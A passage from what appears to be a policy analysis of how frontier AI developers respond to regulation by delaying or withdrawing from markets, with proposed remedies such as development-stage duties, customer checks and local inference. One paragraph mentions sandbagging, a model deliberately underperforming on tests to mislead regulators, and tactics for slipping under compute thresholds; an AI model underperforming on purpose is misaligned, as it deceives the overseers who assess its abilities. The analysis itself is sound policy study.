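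The Brussels effect also depends on companies expecting the rules to last. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned in January that announcing strict AI rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter. The warning applies less to frontier models, because the July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the duties for models. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* makes the more basic objection that companies may comply only to manage risk, not because they endorse European values. If so, they have no reason to keep complying once the risk is gone.

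### Most past delays had little to do with AI safety law

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection was the main barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. But the data cover only the first ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose models and end before the Commission could enforce them.

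Companies sometimes give other reasons. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links three delays to three EU laws: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. A company's explanation is useful evidence, but a company that wants a law loosened has a reason to blame it.

Uncertainty about a law can matter as much as its content. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a multimodal model from the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024). It still planned to release the model in the UK, where data-protection law was similar, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. GovAI thinks the wider gap between the EU and the UK probably exists because the EU enforces its rules more aggressively and has been slow to clarify how they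 apply to language models. In the formula, *C* would be about the same in both places, but *E* would be higher in the EU.

Clearer guidance could therefore bring some models back without weakening any protection. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, wants policymakers to count delays as a drawback when they design AI rules.

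A company unsure about a law can also delay its launch instead of leaving the market. Anthropic released the Claude 3 Opus web app in Europe 71 days after releasing it in the United States. If the developer in the example waited that long, it would give up about $39 million of its $200 million profit. European programmers could use Claude 3 Opus through the API from the first day, so the capability was available in Europe despite the app's delay.

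Nine of the 68 cases had a main cause other than regulation, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Security is another reason, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a growing pattern of AI companies restricting releases because of it. A developer that withholds a model on security grounds isn't trying to save on compliance, so a lighter law wouldn't persuade it to release the model.

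Industry groups argue that the rules also hold back European companies. In a survey by the trade group The App Association, nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of small American companies, a gap of about 16 percentage points (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The survey covered delays to companies' own products, not their access to frontier models.

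### Ways to stay outside the AI Act

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Their taxonomy includes a tactic only if it follows the letter of the AI Act, defeats the Act's purpose and makes economic sense. They sort the tactics into three tiers by how much of the Act a company escapes.

1. Scope. The company arranges its business so that the Act doesn't apply at all.
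2. Exemptions. The company presents its work as scientific research or open source, which the Act treats more lightly.
3. Categories. The company accepts that the Act applies but tries to end up in a class with fewer duties.

In one first-tier tactic, an AI system outside the EU gives its output to a person who is also outside the EU, and that person makes a decision about a European. The company could argue that only a human decision entered the EU. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's drafters anticipated something like this in recital 22. This argument would be especially weak if the person approved nearly everything the system proposed.

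The taxonomy describes what a rational company might try, but it doesn't measure how often companies do it. The Act was too new in 2025 to have produced many documented cases, so Yew and colleagues rely partly on older examples from other industries. For instance, after the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

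A frontier developer has little use for many of these tactics. It can avoid the model duties more simply by not supplying the model in Europe, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The third tier is more relevant. A developer might distil a large model into one below the compute threshold, spread training over so many machines that the total is hard to measure, or choose benchmarks on which its model looks unremarkable.

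Yew and colleagues also include "sandbagging", making a model deliberately underperform on tests, but it probably doesn't belong in their taxonomy. They compare it to Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, which was illegal, and a provider that misled the Commission about its model's abilities would probably be breaking the AI Act too.

They recommend independent risk assessments, clearer standards for open-source releases and an agreed way to count computing power when training is spread out. They also want lawmakers to clarify that a company stays within the Act if it ignores illegitimate use of its product in Europe. That would help against a developer that knows people there are getting past its geofence and does nothing, but it would not bring a developer that really supplies nobody in Europe back within the Act.

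### Harm can reach a country that the service doesn't

A faulty heater sold only in Ohio can't start a fire in Lyon, but someone can use a model on a server in Ohio to attack a hospital in Lyon, even if no one in France can open an account.

The formula leaves this harm out because the developer doesn't normally pay for it. Suppose compliance would prevent $100 million a year in expected damage in the excluded country. At *k* = 0.8, the developer gains $20 million by leaving, and the country loses that protection. Lawsuits or damage to its reputation might make the developer bear some of that cost, but probably not all of it.

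The excluded country may also lose defensive help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a place in Project Glasswing but gained access to Mythos 5 only three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). If an open equivalent appears about six months after a new capability, as CEPS estimates, a three-month wait uses up half the time available to prepare.

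That time matters because AI's hacking abilities have improved quickly. CEPS reports that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a Stanford set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5 to 96 percent in about two years, excluding Mythos. It argues that restraint by companies with closed models lasts only until open models catch up. Most open models come from American and Chinese laboratories, and CEPS thinks Europe has very little influence over them.

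Safety work in one country can also protect people in another. If California's law leads a developer to find and repair a weak safeguard, the repair also protects a hospital in Lyon, even if the developer doesn't offer its model in France. For dangerous capabilities, whether some government can make the developer do this safety work therefore matters more than which countries it serves.

### Four remedies

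Governments could respond in four main ways, each of which changes a different part of the developer's calculation.

| Remedy | Gap it closes | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that begin at development | Leaving a market no longer ends the duty | Testing models that the company may never sell | Developers, and scholars who prefer rules on uses |
| Customer checks by cloud companies and model sellers | Hidden users behind intermediaries | Identity checks and records for many small customers | Privacy groups, resellers and some customers |
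| Inference confined to a jurisdiction | Processing in places the regulator can't reach | Local computing capacity | Cloud companies and countries with few data centres |
| Agreements between states | Moving to a country with lighter rules | Long negotiations and shared inspection bodies | Governments that guard their sovereignty or hope to attract developers |

#### Duties that begin at development

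If a duty begins at development, as in California, leaving a market doesn't remove *C*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. That argument is strongest for a developer that already sells related models in Europe.

Development duties work only if the government can enforce them against the developer. Kenya could pass the same law as California but would have trouble enforcing it against a laboratory in San Francisco that had no Kenyan staff, assets or customers.

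In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object to regulating general-purpose models as such. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and each use carries different risks. A rule for the whole model therefore has to rely on features like size or training compute, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would instead regulate particular uses and everyone whose decisions contribute to the risk.

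This is a good argument about hiring or lending, where the user is a company that a regulator can inspect. It is less convincing for hacking, because a criminal group won't follow rules on how to use a model. The developer may be the only party in the chain that can reduce the risk and that a regulator can reach. Wang and colleagues' doubts about testing are harder to answer. They point out that benchmark tasks often don't resemble what people do with a model, so a duty to evaluate may produce a report that reveals little about the danger.

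#### Customer checks

Customer checks reduce *k*. If they cut *k* from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example, the developer loses $40 million by leaving the market instead of gaining $20 million. The checks also help a developer that excludes a territory for security reasons, because fewer excluded users get through.

Banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions under international standards against money laundering. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers this system the closest existing parallel to governing how people use AI models. The system shows that regulated companies can check a huge number of small transactions, but it took thirty years to build and needed cooperation among more than 200 jurisdictions.

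AI companies and cloud platforms already identify account holders and keep logs, though not to the standard required of banks. They could add ownership tests like Anthropic's. Intermediaries can add oversight as well as remove it. For example, Google's cloud keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy.

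The main objection is privacy. Government monitoring of individual requests to a model is closer to reading people's messages than to reviewing a company's accounts, as Ansari points out. Checking only customers' identities would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't reveal that an identified customer was planning an attack.

#### Inference confined to a jurisdiction

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A government could require companies to run inference for local users on servers inside its territory. Local officials could then inspect the operator or order it to stop.

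Companies already sell versions of this service. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers could choose to have their requests handled in the United States or anywhere in the world. Such settings record where a company receives and routes a request, but they don't record which physical chip answers it or establish who sent it.

The requirement could also backfire, because local servers add to the cost of staying. If they raised *C* + *E* from $60 million to $110 million, leaving would pay if the developer could keep more than 45 percent of its profit, rather than more than 70 percent.

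#### Agreements between states

An agreement that required the same safety work in every major market would remove most of what a developer saves by leaving one of them. Its members could also require onward-transfer clauses like the EU's clause on Russia, and accept each other's test results so that developers didn't have to repeat the tests. But a country that stayed out could attract developers by offering lighter rules, and the agreement would do little about a government that built dangerous models itself.

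### Which measures are ready and whom they can't reach

Ansari rates twenty measures for governing models while people use them. Six monitor use, seven verify what a company reports and seven restrict what users or models can do. Ansari based the ratings mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's cloud platform.

Fifteen of the twenty measures are already available as commercial products, including customer identification, output filters, rate limits and regional processing. Two more could be ready in about two to three years. Another two need five to ten years of research, and the last, which would track the energy used by each request, is speculative. The measures still in research are mostly ways to prove cryptographically which model produced an answer.

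A measure counts as "ready" if a company sells the underlying technology, whether or not the measure would satisfy a regulator or stop a determined opponent. A second person independently rated seven of the measures and gave five the same rating, which is reassuring, but seven is a small sample.

Ansari found that thirteen of the twenty measures were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and only three against a highly capable one, such as an intelligence service. Like geofences, the measures work best against the people least likely to cause a catastrophe.

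Seventeen of the measures failed against a state that runs a model on its own servers, and the other three offered only partial protection. Ansari counts rate limiting among the three because an operator would still need a commercial platform to reach a large scale, but that may be too generous, since a government with its own data centres might not need one.

People who retrain a model are also hard to restrain. Further training can remove safeguards built into the weights, though a separate filter on a cloud company's servers can stay in place if the person doesn't control those servers. Someone who runs published weights on their own computer avoids the cloud platform. Ansari would then rely on controlling the chips, which does little to restrict a model that runs on a few ordinary machines.

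National rules on use also don't bind a foreign developer that neither sells nor operates in the country. Ansari notes that much of the world has little influence over how companies train models and can realistically govern only how people use them. When a developer withdraws from one of these countries, the government loses most of its influence over the developer, even if its citizens still reach the model through a relay.
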